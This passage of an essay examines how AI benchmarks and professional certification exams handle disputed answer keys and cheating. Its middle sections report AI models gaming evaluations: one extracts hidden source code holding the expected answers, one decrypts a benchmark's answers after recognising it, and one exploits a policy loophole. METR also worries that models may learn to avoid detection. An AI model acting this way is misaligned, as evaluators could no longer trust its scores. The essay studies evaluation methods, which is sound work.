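Here K is the number of groups, s̄ₖ is the average score in group k and s̄ is the overall average. With three votes in each group, both group averages are 0.6 and DS is 0. With five votes in one group and one in the other, the averages are 1 and 0.2, and DS is (0.4² + 0.4²)/2 = 0.16. The developer should look into the second pattern before choosing a key, although ten raters are too few to rule out chance.

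AI raters don't remove the problem. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label replies about drugs and weapons from the safety dataset BeaverTails, and each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of the replies. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small open model to rate images as a member of a given demographic group would. The rank correlation between its ratings and the real group's was only about 0.23, compared with 0.02 when the model wasn't told the group. A larger model might do better, but a developer would still have to check its ratings against people's.

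### Scoring a six-to-four split

Suppose a model answers the padlock prompt by explaining the trick, and six of ten raters call the reply unsafe. To see how the scoring rule affects a whole test, suppose also that the test has 100 items and that raters split the same way on 20 of them, including this one. The model passes 72 of the 80 undisputed items and gives the same kind of reply to all 20 disputed ones.

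| Scoring rule | Points for the padlock reply | Score on the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Majority key | 0 | 72% |
| Panel consensus | 0 or 1, as the panel agrees | between 72% and 92% |
| Exclude items without agreement | not scored | 90% (72 of 80) |
| Spread of judgements | 0.4 | 80% |
| Stated policy | 0 or 1, depending on the policy | 72% or 92%, if the policy treats all 20 alike |

The model's replies are the same in every row. If the model had to score at least 75 percent before its developer could release it, the choice of scoring rule would determine whether it qualified.

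A majority key is easy to produce, but six votes out of ten are weak evidence of what most people think. If the population were evenly divided, ten random raters would produce six or more "unsafe" votes 38 percent of the time. Many datasets use only three raters. If 60 percent of people consider the reply unsafe, the majority key from three raters will still be "safe" 35 percent of the time. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) argues that majority voting presents a value judgement as a fact, but acknowledges that, with three annotators, a two-to-one split may only mean that one of them misread the post. Its evidence covers only the boundary between hateful and offensive posts in one dataset.

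Raters can discover such misreadings by discussing the item. One may have pictured a burglar and another someone feeding the neighbour's rabbits. If two of the four who voted "safe" change their minds, the panel has eight votes for "unsafe" and may reasonably call that consensus. But the result then depends on who was on the panel and who was most persuasive. DICES shows this risk, since a verified expert label can still differ from what most of the public thinks.

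Excluding a disputed item avoids choosing between the two sides. The developer has to set the required level of agreement in advance, for example eight votes out of ten. This doesn't work very well with few raters. If a population is divided 60 to 40 on an item, three raters drawn from it will all agree 28 percent of the time, and the item will look undisputed.

Scoring against the spread of judgements keeps the disagreement in the result. A reply that four of ten raters accepted and six judged unsafe scores 0.4. The method is better suited to models that judge content than to models that write it. A judge that puts the probability that the reply is unsafe at 0.6 has a squared error of 0 against the raters' split, while a judge that is certain it is unsafe has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. A majority key reverses these errors, so the judge that correctly predicted the disagreement gets the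 worse score.

*SimBench* (2025), which tests how well language models simulate human behaviour, includes DICES questions with an average of 72 human responses each. In one, a chatbot tells somebody "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though", and the options are that the reply is unsafe, that it isn't, or "unsure". A model that accurately predicts the proportion of people who chose each option has learned something about people's opinions, but this doesn't show that its own replies are safe.

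Partial credit for written replies also ignores how serious the raters' objections are. If six of ten raters object to a reply, it earns 0.4 whether they fear it will cause a burglary or find it slightly irresponsible. A separate severity rating would help, but only 36 of the 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* distinguish levels of harm.

The remaining option is to state whose policy the answer key expresses. The reply might pass under AILuminate's standard because the trick is common knowledge. It would fail under a policy that forbade any help with getting into other people's property. The developer then claims only that the model follows the stated policy. Raters are still useful because their disagreements show where the policy is unclear, but they no longer decide what is right.

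A company could write a lenient policy and pass its own test. Naming the policy at least lets others object to it. Two companies' scores are comparable only if both come from the same policy. Over time, people also forget that somebody chose the answer key. *The Benchmark Trap* describes how this happened with RealToxicityPrompts, whose scores come from an automated service called Perspective API. Researchers came to treat the service's output as the standard for toxicity, despite its known biases. The service is due to close, so it may become impossible to score new models by the same rule.

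When a score decides whether a company releases a model, a stated policy is probably the best of the five, with the raters' votes published beside it. Users can then see what the company promised and how many people would object.

### The case for dropping disputed items

A test developer has good reasons to leave disputed items out. A different panel might have produced the opposite answer key, so these items add a lot of noise to the score. It also seems unfair to penalize a company for a reply that four people in ten consider fine. The developer should certainly drop an item whose raters misread the task, or at least send it to new raters with better instructions, because the disagreement isn't about safety.

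But dropping disputed items can remove the ones that matter most. Suppose a second model also passes 72 of the 80 undisputed items but refuses all 20 disputed requests, and the raters accept the refusals. Under the majority key, it scores 92 percent and the first model scores 72. Without the disputed items, both score 90 percent, because their totals differed only on those items.

The undisputed items are also likely to be the easy ones. Nearly every model refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions. People who buy or regulate chatbots presumably know this already, and need the test to show where sensible models behave differently.

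Deleting disputed items may also affect some subjects more than others. In the study of AI-generated images, the conventional policy raters and two automated classifiers missed many bias problems that the larger, more varied group noticed, but missed fewer problems with explicit images. A developer who keeps only the items everyone agrees on may therefore lose much of the material on bias.

Rastogi and colleagues took the opposite approach and selected the most disputed images first. Each image had six earlier labels, one from the person who submitted it as unsafe and five from trained policy raters. Images with a three-to-three split were taken first and unanimous ones last. This suited their study of disagreement, but a release test made up entirely of disputed items would be hard to interpret, since almost any score would depend on which label the key used for each item.

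Oesterling and colleagues suggest another way to protect minority views, which is to add each underrepresented group's own rules to the majority's. Anything that one of those groups considers harmful would then count as unsafe. However, the rules can't record that a group finds the majority too strict, so the combined standard can only become more cautious, and the tea would probably fail it. Anyone who used this standard as an answer key would also need to test whether the extra caution leads to excessive refusal.

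A developer can keep the 20 disputed items and report them separately from the rest. The first model's result could read "72 of 80 undisputed items correct; replies to the other 20 accepted by 40 percent of raters". Only the first part would count toward a cut score. This is less convenient than a single percentage, but it avoids treating the padlock item as if it had a settled answer.

### When an agent finds an unforeseen solution

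An agent can also reach a task's goal in a way that the person who wrote the scoring rule never considered. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a case from τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer-service work. The model played an airline agent helping a distressed customer who wanted to change flights on a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy forbids changes to such tickets, so the answer key required the model to refuse.

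But the policy let passengers change cabin, and it allowed flight changes in the higher cabins. Opus 4.5 upgraded the customer first and then changed the flights, which the benchmark scored as a failure. In its announcement, Anthropic called the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", a passage that dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) highlighted on release day.

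The longer technical document that Anthropic published with the model describes the behaviour less favourably, under the heading "Policy loophole discovery in agentic tasks". Both descriptions are fair. The agent followed the written rules at every step, but those rules were probably meant to stop people with cheap tickets from changing flights, so the airline might consider the agent disobedient even though a customer would consider it helpful.

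Anthropic found that the model stopped using the loophole when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a change. This suggests that the item's original policy was vague, and the test developer could fix it by adding that rule. Under the old wording, a score of zero doesn't show that the model ignores instructions. The developer could instead accept both solutions, but the item would then test whether the model follows the letter of a policy rather than its purpose.

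### Three scores for one model

Cheating is more clearly wrong than the airline upgrade, but it is almost as hard to score. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, faced this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

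| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent (4 of 7) if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50 percent, so how the evaluator treats the three cheating attempts determines whether the horizon is shorter or longer than these tasks. METR also has few long tasks; according to The Decoder, only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more.

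None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt shows whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding an exploit also takes skill. Discarding it is neutral only if the model cheats as often on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. If the model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes likely failures and makes the estimate too high.

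METR doesn't consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Still, publishing all three numbers was right. METR's usual method gives the lowest, which is also the most reassuring in a test of dangerous capability. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" would not know how heavily the result depended on one scoring rule.

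METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so some cases may resemble the airline task, where the developer had a rule in mind but didn't write it down. The developer can reduce these disputes by listing forbidden methods in the task and deciding how to score violations before the first run. If a model cheats, the evaluator can close the loophole and rerun the task, which gives better evidence than any rescoring of the old attempts.

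### When the model recognises the test

A company can also object that its model knew the scenario was a test. If a model writes in its reasoning that the padlock prompt looks like a benchmark item, and then explains the trick, the company may say the model believed that no real shed or neighbour was involved. Models do sometimes notice that they are being tested. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 identified a web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

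The objection has some merit, but it applies to passes as much as to failures. A refusal prompted by suspicion of a test is little evidence of how the model would respond to a real burglar. Suppose a refusal test has 200 items and the model's responses express suspicion on 60 of them. The model passes 57 of those 60 (95%) and 112 of the other 140 (80%).

| Items counted | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
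| All items | 169 of 200 | 84.5% |
| All except failures with suspicion | 169 of 197 | 85.8% |
| Only items without suspicion | 112 of 140 | 80% |

If the company removes only the three failures it wants to excuse, the score rises, but applying the same argument to every item lowers the score by 4.5 points. An evaluator who accepts the objection should therefore apply it to every item where the model voiced suspicion, whatever the result.

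Even the 80 percent is uncertain, because the items that looked artificial may also have been the easiest, and the model may have recognised others as tests without writing that it had. A better check is to rewrite the suspicious items with more realistic details, such as the neighbour's name and a reason for the visit, and run both versions. If the model refuses the artificial version but helps with the realistic one, the original passes were misleading. If it helps with both, recognising the test doesn't explain the failure. Similar results on both versions are reassuring only if the model didn't recognise the rewritten version as a test too.

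METR says it may become more worried if future models show much less misbehaviour, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

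## How professional examinations handle challenges to questions

Many professional certifiers publish rules for handling disputed questions. Some certifiers refuse to consider any objection to a question, and others may accept that a question was flawed but leave the candidate's result unchanged.

### Challenges, appeals and complaints

The International Code Council, which certifies building inspectors and other people who enforce construction codes, separates four kinds of objection in *Challenges vs. Appeals*. A technical challenge is an objection to the validity of an exam question, and an operational challenge is an objection to the conditions in the test centre. An appeal is a request for a committee to reverse a certification decision. A complaint is any other objection to the process or the people in it.

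In the council's examples, a man who fails the commercial building exam by one point and thinks a question was incorrect should file a technical challenge. A woman who fails another exam by one point because a marching band was performing outside should file an operational challenge, and may get a free exam once the test centre confirms her account. Someone who wants to contest the annulment of his result after a disciplinary hearing should appeal.

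These cases need different remedies. The marching band disturbed the people in one building, and a free retake gives each of them another chance. A wrong answer key affects everyone who saw the question, so a free retake for the one person who noticed would leave the rest with the wrong mark.

Some certifiers consider only complaints about how an exam was run. IC&RC, whose examinations certify addiction counsellors, accepts grievances about the testing situation and sometimes offers a free retake, but a grievance can't challenge the content of an exam or overturn a fail. Similarly, a draft policy for ambulance staff, the National Registry of EMTs' *Reconsideration of Adverse Examination Related Decisions*, lets candidates who fail ask for reconsideration only if the registry didn't follow its own rules for running the exam.

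### From objection to decision

A building inspector who takes an International Code Council exam has 30 calendar days afterward to file a technical challenge. On the council's *Technical Challenge Form*, the candidate explains why a specific question may be invalid. Candidates don't need to remember the exact wording, because the council has a record of the questions each person saw and can find the right one from keywords. Staff won't review a request to recheck every question the candidate missed.

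Staff then judge the challenge on its merits and on any documents the candidate sent. They can consult the committee that approved the question. Under the International Code Council's *Certification Committee Rules of Procedure* (2024), they must decide within 15 business days, without a hearing. If they reject the challenge, they tell the candidate, and the rules set out no further step for disputing the question.

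Appeals about certification status go to a separate committee, whose members can't be actively involved in writing exams. The committee holds a hearing at which the appellant may call witnesses, and its decision is final.

Under one harsh condition on the form, a candidate who retakes the exam before receiving a reply forfeits the challenge. Someone who needs the certificate for a job may have to choose between retaking the exam soon and keeping the challenge open.

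Microsoft allows 15 calendar days for challenges to its certification exams, and a review takes about two weeks. The candidate must identify a specific question and argue that it is inaccurate. Microsoft rejects challenges to a question's appropriateness, to the scoring method and to the exam as a whole. A candidate can therefore argue that the answer key is wrong about an obscure setting, but not that administrators don't need to know it. Microsoft leaves that judgment to the panel of technical and job experts who review the questions.

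The American Nurses Credentialing Center (ANCC) is stricter still. Its *Appeal Policy & Procedure* bars appeals against the examination, individual questions, the validity of the content and the passing score. Nurses can appeal if ANCC denies, suspends or revokes their certification, but they must show that ANCC misapplied its eligibility criteria, that a factual error affected the outcome, or that its complaints committee didn't follow published rules. Three disinterested members of the certification commission review the papers without a hearing and give written reasons. They normally have 90 business days, and nobody can appeal their decision.

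Two other certifiers accept challenges to questions but give candidates short deadlines. CCE's *Examination Appeals*, which covers counselling and related credentials, allows one week. EC-Council's *Exam Development Procedure & Item Challenge*, which covers cybersecurity exams, allows three calendar days.

| Certifier | Can candidates challenge a question? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| International Code Council | Yes | 30 calendar days |
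| Microsoft | Yes, if they say it is inaccurate | 15 calendar days |
| CCE | Yes, if they believe it caused them to fail | One week |
| EC-Council | Yes | Three calendar days |
| IC&RC | No | 14 calendar days, for test conditions |
| ANCC | No | 20 business days, for certification decisions |

A short time limit is partly justified because candidates don't take a copy of the exam home and soon forget the details. But three days is little time to find a manual that proves the answer key wrong.

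These procedures also draw challenges mostly from candidates who failed. CCE accepts content challenges only from people who failed, and the International Code Council doesn't give scores to people who passed. Neither organization is likely to find out through a challenge that a faulty question helped an incompetent candidate pass. AI companies have a similar incentive to dispute only the items that lower their models' scores.

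### Microsoft's reason for leaving results alone

Most challenges to Microsoft's exams don't change the result. Microsoft explains that even if a question is flawed, it can't assume that the candidate would have answered correctly without the flaw.

For some flawed questions, it is generous to award the point to a candidate who picked the wrong option. Suppose the right answer depends on the version of a program, and the question doesn't give the version. A candidate who picks the wrong option may know the subject thoroughly or not at all, and her answer doesn't show which.

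But Microsoft can't assume that she would have answered a sound question wrongly either, and giving her no point has the same effect as assuming it. If she answered 34 of the other 49 questions correctly, a reasonable estimate of her chance on a sound question of average difficulty is 34/49, or 69 percent, so giving her the point is a better guess than withholding it. Removing the question for everybody avoids both guesses, but it also has side effects.

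This reason doesn't apply when the answer key is wrong. If the key lists B but the correct answer is C, a candidate who chose C answered correctly, and nobody has to guess how she would have done on a better question. Microsoft's explanation doesn't distinguish this case from that of an ambiguous question, but Microsoft says only that "most" challenges leave the result unchanged, so it may well correct such errors.

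A better argument for rarely changing results is that one question seldom decides whether somebody passes. A candidate who is five points short will still fail if she gains one. Under its rule, CCE accordingly asks candidates to claim that the lost credit made them fail.

Microsoft's reasoning would be more dangerous in a test of what an AI model can do. Counting doubtful answers as failures in a professional exam tends to keep unqualified people out, but counting the five dead servers as failures in the hypothetical break-in test could help a dangerous model get released.

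### What the standards require

The two sets of accreditation rules for certifiers leave a lot of room for these differences. The final draft of the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 17024 defines an appeal as a request by an applicant, candidate or certified person to reconsider any decision about the certification status they want. Anyone can make a complaint, which is any other expression of dissatisfaction with the certifier or a certified person that calls for a response.

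The Singapore Accreditation Council's *ISO/IEC 17024:2012 Checklist* turns the requirements of the standard's previous edition into questions for assessors. A certifier must have a documented appeals process and publish a description of it. It must acknowledge each appeal, report on progress and give the outcome. Nobody involved in the original decision can decide the appeal, and those who decide it must consider the outcomes of similar appeals. The certifier can't penalize anyone for appealing, and it must correct any problems it finds.

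The 2026 edition still has a clause on appeals, but ISO aligned the document with wording shared by its other certification standards, so the details may have changed. PECB's *Complaint and Appeal Policy* already cites the new clause.

The checklist doesn't mention challenges to individual questions. A candidate who thinks a bad question made her fail could argue that her objection fits the definition of an appeal, because she is asking the certifier to reconsider a decision about her status. If the certifier treats her objection as a complaint instead, the checklist still requires someone not previously involved to make or approve the decision. In either case, the person who wrote the question shouldn't make the final decision about it.

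It is less clear how far the standards of the National Commission for Certifying Agencies (NCCA) differ from ISO/IEC 17024 in practice. The National Registry of EMTs lists both as references for its draft policy, so it apparently believes that a process limited to errors in running the exam is compatible with both.

### Checking the key before scores go out

Certifiers who receive few or no challenges need another way to find bad questions. They usually check the answer key after candidates take the exam but before releasing scores. Staff calculate each question's difficulty and discrimination, and count how often strong and weak candidates chose each option. Subject experts then review the suspicious questions and correct the key or drop the question.

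Suppose 1,000 people take an exam and the key for one question is B. The table shows which options the 250 highest scorers and the 250 lowest scorers chose.

| Option | Highest scorers | Lowest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 60 |
| B (key) | 40 | 85 |
| C | 180 | 55 |
| D | 15 | 50 |

Only 16 percent of the highest scorers chose the keyed answer, compared with 34 percent of the lowest. For option C, the figures are 72 and 22 percent. The person who typed the key probably entered the wrong letter, and an expert can confirm this in a minute. The check finds the error without a complaint, and before the certifier issues scores that it would later have to withdraw. The 85 weak candidates who gained from the error would never have reported it.

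The Singapore Accreditation Council lists a broader requirement for certifiers to use methods such as collecting statistics to reconfirm, at justified intervals, that each exam is fair, valid and reliable. Certifiers don't necessarily have to do this before every release of scores.

An exam that shows candidates their results immediately can't include this step, so its developers have to collect the data earlier. EC-Council runs a beta exam and analyses the difficulty and discrimination of its questions before choosing those for the live exam. In *Tempting the Medicine Freaks*, the journalist David Owen (1985) reports that the Educational Testing Service (ETS) tried out new questions for the SAT, the American university admissions test, in a section that didn't count toward students' scores. He also describes how colleagues reviewed each finished test by answering every question and writing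 comments.

An AI evaluator could likewise withhold a model's score until someone has read the suspicious items. But the counts in the table would be much less convincing with results from only a few dozen models.

### The rolling circle

A mathematics question on the SAT of May 1, 1982 shows the limits of such checks. The figure showed circle A touching circle B, which had three times its radius. The question asked how many revolutions A would make while rolling around B before its centre returned to its starting point. The options were 3/2, 3, 6, 9/2 and 9.

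The intended answer was 3, because B's circumference is three times A's, but the right answer is 4. If r is the radius of A, the radius of B is 3r and the centre of A travels around a circle of radius 4r. A turns once each time its centre moves 2πr, so it makes 2π(4r)/(2πr) = 4 turns. Scientific American's *The SAT Problem That Everybody Got Wrong* suggests imagining a coin rolling around a poppy seed. The coin turns once even though the distance around the seed is almost nothing.

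Three New York high-school students discovered the error separately, according to Education Week's *Students Outsmart S.A.T. Again; 300,000 Tests Will Be Rescored* (1982). The College Board, which sponsors the SAT, dropped the question, rescored the mathematics section for 300,000 students, and told 3,000 colleges to expect new results. It said most scores would stay the same and others could change by up to 10 points on a scale from 200 to 800.

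The College Board removed the question for everyone because no student could have answered it correctly. It didn't ask whether the three students would have answered a sound version correctly, which Microsoft's reasoning would require.

A key check would probably have missed this flaw. Students who knew how circumference depends on radius would tend to choose 3, while weaker students would be more likely to guess. The question would look easy enough for good students and seem to separate them well from weaker ones. ETS had presumably seen similar results when it tried the question out. If the reviewers answered the question themselves, as Owen describes for the verbal section, they probably chose 3 as well. Both methods fail when capable people make the same mistake. This question needed outsiders who would think about it longer than the exam allowed and could get an error corrected.

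### New York's disclosure law

New York had passed a law in 1979 to give outsiders that chance. According to Walsh (1990), in *New York Test-Disclosure Law Illegal, Judge Rules*, consumer and civil-rights groups lobbied for it so that test-takers could learn from their mistakes and challenge wrong or biased answers. The law required companies to give the state their standardized tests and studies of the tests' validity and fairness. Test-takers could obtain the questions, their own answers and the correct answers. ETS and the College Board lobbied against the law but adopted a similar policy nationwide once it passed.

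Public.Law's *N.Y. Education Law Section 343* requires test companies to tell people how they review challenges to a question's answer key, scoring or wording.

New York's disclosure law probably did not expose the error in the rolling circle question, because the College Board admitted the mistake before the deadline for filing the questions with the state. An Associated Press report in the Michigan Daily (1982) says the admission came on a Monday, which was May 24, 23 days after the exam. The New York State Senate's *Disclosure of test contents* sets the filing deadline at 30 days after the results come out. The students may have remembered the question from the exam.

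Disclosure made it easier to check a suspicion, but few challenges succeeded. The director of FairTest, an advocacy group critical of the SAT, told Walsh that there had been hundreds of challenges to ETS tests since the law passed, of which about a dozen succeeded and four led to rescoring. Even if "hundreds" means only 200, only about 6 percent succeeded. ETS's president said that people had found four errors in the SAT and its preliminary version between 1980 and 1985, two of which required rescoring.

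Education Week had already described the rolling-circle question as the fourth SAT error in two years. If both counts are right, nobody found another in the three years that followed. ETS may have become more careful once outsiders could read its questions, or outsiders may have lost interest. About 6 percent of SAT takers paid the $10 fee to see their exam booklets. The College Board said most students who asked for them were high scorers from affluent families, so fewer people may have been looking for mistakes that mainly affected other students.

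Secrecy can also protect questions that are defensible but not very good. Owen obtained ETS's confidential reviews of the verbal section of the May 1982 SAT because they had become evidence in a court case. One reviewer worried that critics might object to a question pairing "phoenix" with "immortality". The person assembling the test replied "Think we can defend" and kept it. Owen is hostile to ETS and chose his examples, but the exchange shows staff asking whether they could justify an answer to a critic, not just whether it was the best answer.

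The argument for secrecy is mainly about the supply of questions. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which runs the medical school admission test, sued in 1980, arguing that disclosure would force it to write an expensive new test every time and would eventually use up the usable questions. Suppose a certifier has 1,000 good questions and gives a 100-question exam. If it publishes each exam, it will run out of questions after ten. Keeping the questions secret lets it reuse them for years and compare new candidates with old ones on the same questions.

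In January 1990 a federal judge ruled that New York's disclosure requirement conflicted with copyright law, noting that coaching companies could easily use the published questions. The ruling applied directly only to the medical colleges. In April, ETS, the College Board and other testing agencies filed their own suit seeking to offer some examinations in New York without disclosing them (Walsh, 1990, *Test-Makers File Challenge to N.Y. Disclosure Law*).

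The present law is a compromise. Before each testing year, companies name the dates on which they will use the test versions they must disclose, so a student can choose one of those dates. Companies have three years to file the other versions, according to FindLaw. A separate rule for the medical admission test requires its questions to be filed only once every four years, according to LegalFix's *Disclosure of Test Contents* (2019).

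AILuminate's division of its prompts into practice and official sets is a similar compromise. In both systems, critics can judge the secret part by the part they can inspect. That doesn't help a student whose exam contained an error in the secret part. If she has to wait three years to see the question, she may be most of the way through university by then, or have gone to a different one because of her score.

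## How AI developers dispute the items they are tested on

AI developers who dispute a benchmark item mostly have no form to fill in and no date by which to expect an answer, while candidates who dispute a certification question often have both. Developers instead report errors in the benchmark's code repository, publish their own audits, comment in the documents that accompany a new model, or write to the evaluator. Maintainers rarely promise to reply, and the results have been uneven.

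### Reports, audits and remarks

Many benchmarks keep their files in a public repository where anyone can report a faulty item. This works if the maintainers are attentive. Those of Terminal-Bench 2 seem to be, as they have fixed at least 21 flaws in their tasks. But maintainers don't have to act on reports. One outside auditor reviewed every task in SWE-bench Pro and concluded that 15 to 24 percent were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests demanded details such as the exact name of a class. He says he raised the problem in the benchmark's repository and got no reply.

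Another outsider published an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. In one task, the original program had a bug that made "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The tests reproduced the bug, so a correct solution would fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation five months later, after its own audit. The outsiders may have influenced that decision, but they lacked OpenAI's influence over other users of the benchmark. When a leading company stops reporting a score, others have less reason to use the benchmark. A company can use this to object strongly to a whole benchmark, but it is a poor way to get one item corrected.

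Maintainers also have little to gain from revising finished benchmarks. The researchers who found flawed questions in nine benchmarks by statistical screening have since approached benchmark developers. *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes one of the researchers, Sanmi Koyejo, describing the reaction as "mixed". Most developers agreed that measurements should be more reliable but were often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement. An academic team may have no money left for a benchmark once its paper is out, and its members get more credit for a new test than for repairing an old one.

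A company can also record its objection in a system card, the technical document it publishes with a model. Anthropic did this with the airline task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a permitted route to a forbidden flight change. Readers learn that the company disputes the item, but the benchmark's score stays the same. The company chooses which items to discuss, and it is unlikely to discuss one that its model passed by luck.

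A developer's comments on an evaluator's draft are more useful, because the evaluator can correct a mistake before anyone relies on it. METR says OpenAI's review of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report changed no conclusions, but OpenAI also had the right to approve the report. An evaluator that needs a company's approval to publish, and its cooperation to test the next model, has some reason to accept the company's view of a doubtful item. Letting developers comment on drafts but not approve them would keep most of the benefit.

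### The dispute over Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known public dispute over answer keys concerned Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions that academics and other specialists wrote for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It tests knowledge and reasoning, not safety, but anyone building a difficult test of dangerous knowledge would be tempted to choose questions the same way.

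Contributors could submit a question for human review only if leading AI models failed to answer it. This filter removes easy questions, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose contributors write 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 90 percent of the other 950. Only 95 of those 950 pass the filter. Nearly all 50 questions with wrong keys also pass, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong. Questions with wrong keys then make up about a third of the remaining pool (50 of 145), up from 5 percent.

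Human reviewers could have caught these errors, but the organisers didn't require them to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After the first release in January 2025, the organisers ran a bug bounty, inviting outsiders to report errors. They checked each report by hand and consulted the question's author where appropriate. They also recruited students to solve a sample of the questions and used the results to revise the set.

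Many questions with doubtful answers remained in the exam. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation that builds AI systems for science, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse used an AI system to search the scientific literature for evidence on each answer, then had human experts judge 150 questions. In 29 percent of them, published research directly conflicted with the answer or its explanation. Research supported the answer in 51 percent, and in 19 percent the answer depended on assumptions or on how one read the question.

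One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Laboratories have made only a few atoms of this element, each lasting about a millisecond, and chemists predict that it would be solid at room temperature and unusually reactive for its group. A chemist who knew all this might reasonably answer "radon" on the grounds that oganesson is neither a gas nor part of the Earth's natural matter. An expert could defend either answer, but the exam accepted only oganesson.

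The maintainers then commissioned their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with the key in about 18 percent of cases. This is closer to FutureHouse's estimate than it looks, because even a perfectly random sample of 150 questions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be in the low twenties. The maintainers also included health questions and measured disagreement among experts, whereas FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published research. If an expert shared a common misconception with the question's writer, the maintainers' review would count the answer as agreement, while FutureHouse's might count it as a conflict.

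Both sides also had an interest in the outcome. The maintainers' reputation depended on the exam. FutureHouse builds systems that search scientific papers, which would do better on a test whose keys agreed with the papers. FutureHouse published a smaller set of questions that it considered sound, so others could check its judgement on each one. Even the lower estimate is a serious problem for anyone using the chemistry and biology scores. If 18 percent of the keys are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge would score about 82 percent, and a model that scored higher would probably have matched some of the wrong keys by making the same mistakes as the question writers.

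Within months, the maintainers responded to the criticism with HLE-Rolling, a separate version of the exam that they could keep revising. The challenge succeeded because the questions were public and a well-funded organisation had the staff to check them. A company that suspected a similar error rate in a secret test of pathogen knowledge could not have done the same.

### Contesting a transparency score

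The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a more regular procedure for disputes. Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose about their models. The first edition, in 2023, rated ten companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much energy it used to train a model. The researchers scored the companies from public information, showed them the results before publication and let them contest individual scores.

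For the next edition, in 2024, the researchers asked the companies to report on their own practices. They scored those reports and let the companies respond before settling the final scores. The average score rose from 37 to 58 out of 100. The two editions covered different sets of companies, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but part of the increase came from companies disclosing information that had not been public.

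A company that loses the energy point can show the researchers a public document they missed, which they can check in minutes. It can also argue that the figure it published is precise enough to satisfy the indicator, which requires judgement. Or it can publish the energy figure and earn the point. This last option makes the index unusually easy to open to challenges, because a company that reads the indicators and changes its behaviour to satisfy them becomes more transparent, which is the purpose of the index. With the padlock item, a company could train its model to refuse that one request without making it safer in any other conversation.

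The same openness would suit the parts of a safety evaluation that examine a company's conduct, such as whether it has a procedure for reporting incidents. The evaluator could publish every criterion and discuss every mark for these parts, but tests of a model's behaviour need more protection.

### MLPerf's objection process

MLPerf has the most formal dispute procedure in AI testing. It is a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models, and it is run by MLCommons, which also produces AILuminate. Companies such as chip makers test their own machines and submit their results and code. Competitors inspect one another's submissions before the results are published.

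The rules that MLCommons had in force in 2024 give a sample calendar for this review.

| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Submitters inspect results and code, and file objections by Friday |
| 2 | The submitters concerned reply on Monday, and the review committee decides the easy cases on Tuesday and the rest on Thursday |
| 3 | Submitters correct their work, the committee settles the scores, and companies can withdraw results until Wednesday |
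| 4 | MLCommons publishes everything at once |

An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. The company that files it puts its name on it, others can add theirs, and MLCommons closes the objection if all of them withdraw by the filing deadline. Each submitter must review at least one other submission, so no company can leave all the reviewing to its rivals.

The review committee includes the chairs of the working groups, two MLCommons officers and a representative of every submitter. It tries to reach what the rules call "grudging consensus". If that fails, each submitting organisation gets one vote. People who have submitted nothing vote only to break a tie, and if none of them is able and willing, a random number generator breaks it. MLCommons lets companies vote on objections to their own submissions because their competitors vote too, which it describes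 as a balance of interests.

The committee can waive a correction if the problem changes performance by less than 2 percent in total and doesn't meaningfully affect the ranking. Suppose a machine trains a model in 100 minutes with a small rule violation and would need 101.5 minutes without it. If the next-fastest machine takes 103 minutes, the committee may let the result stand, provided the company fixes the problem in later rounds. But if the next-fastest takes 101 minutes, the violation has changed which machine came first, so the waiver shouldn't apply.

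Any MLCommons member can also object after publication by sending the objection to a working group's chair. At least four MLPerf chairs screen it. If they take it up, an investigator with no conflict of interest writes a short confidential report that includes the accused company's response.

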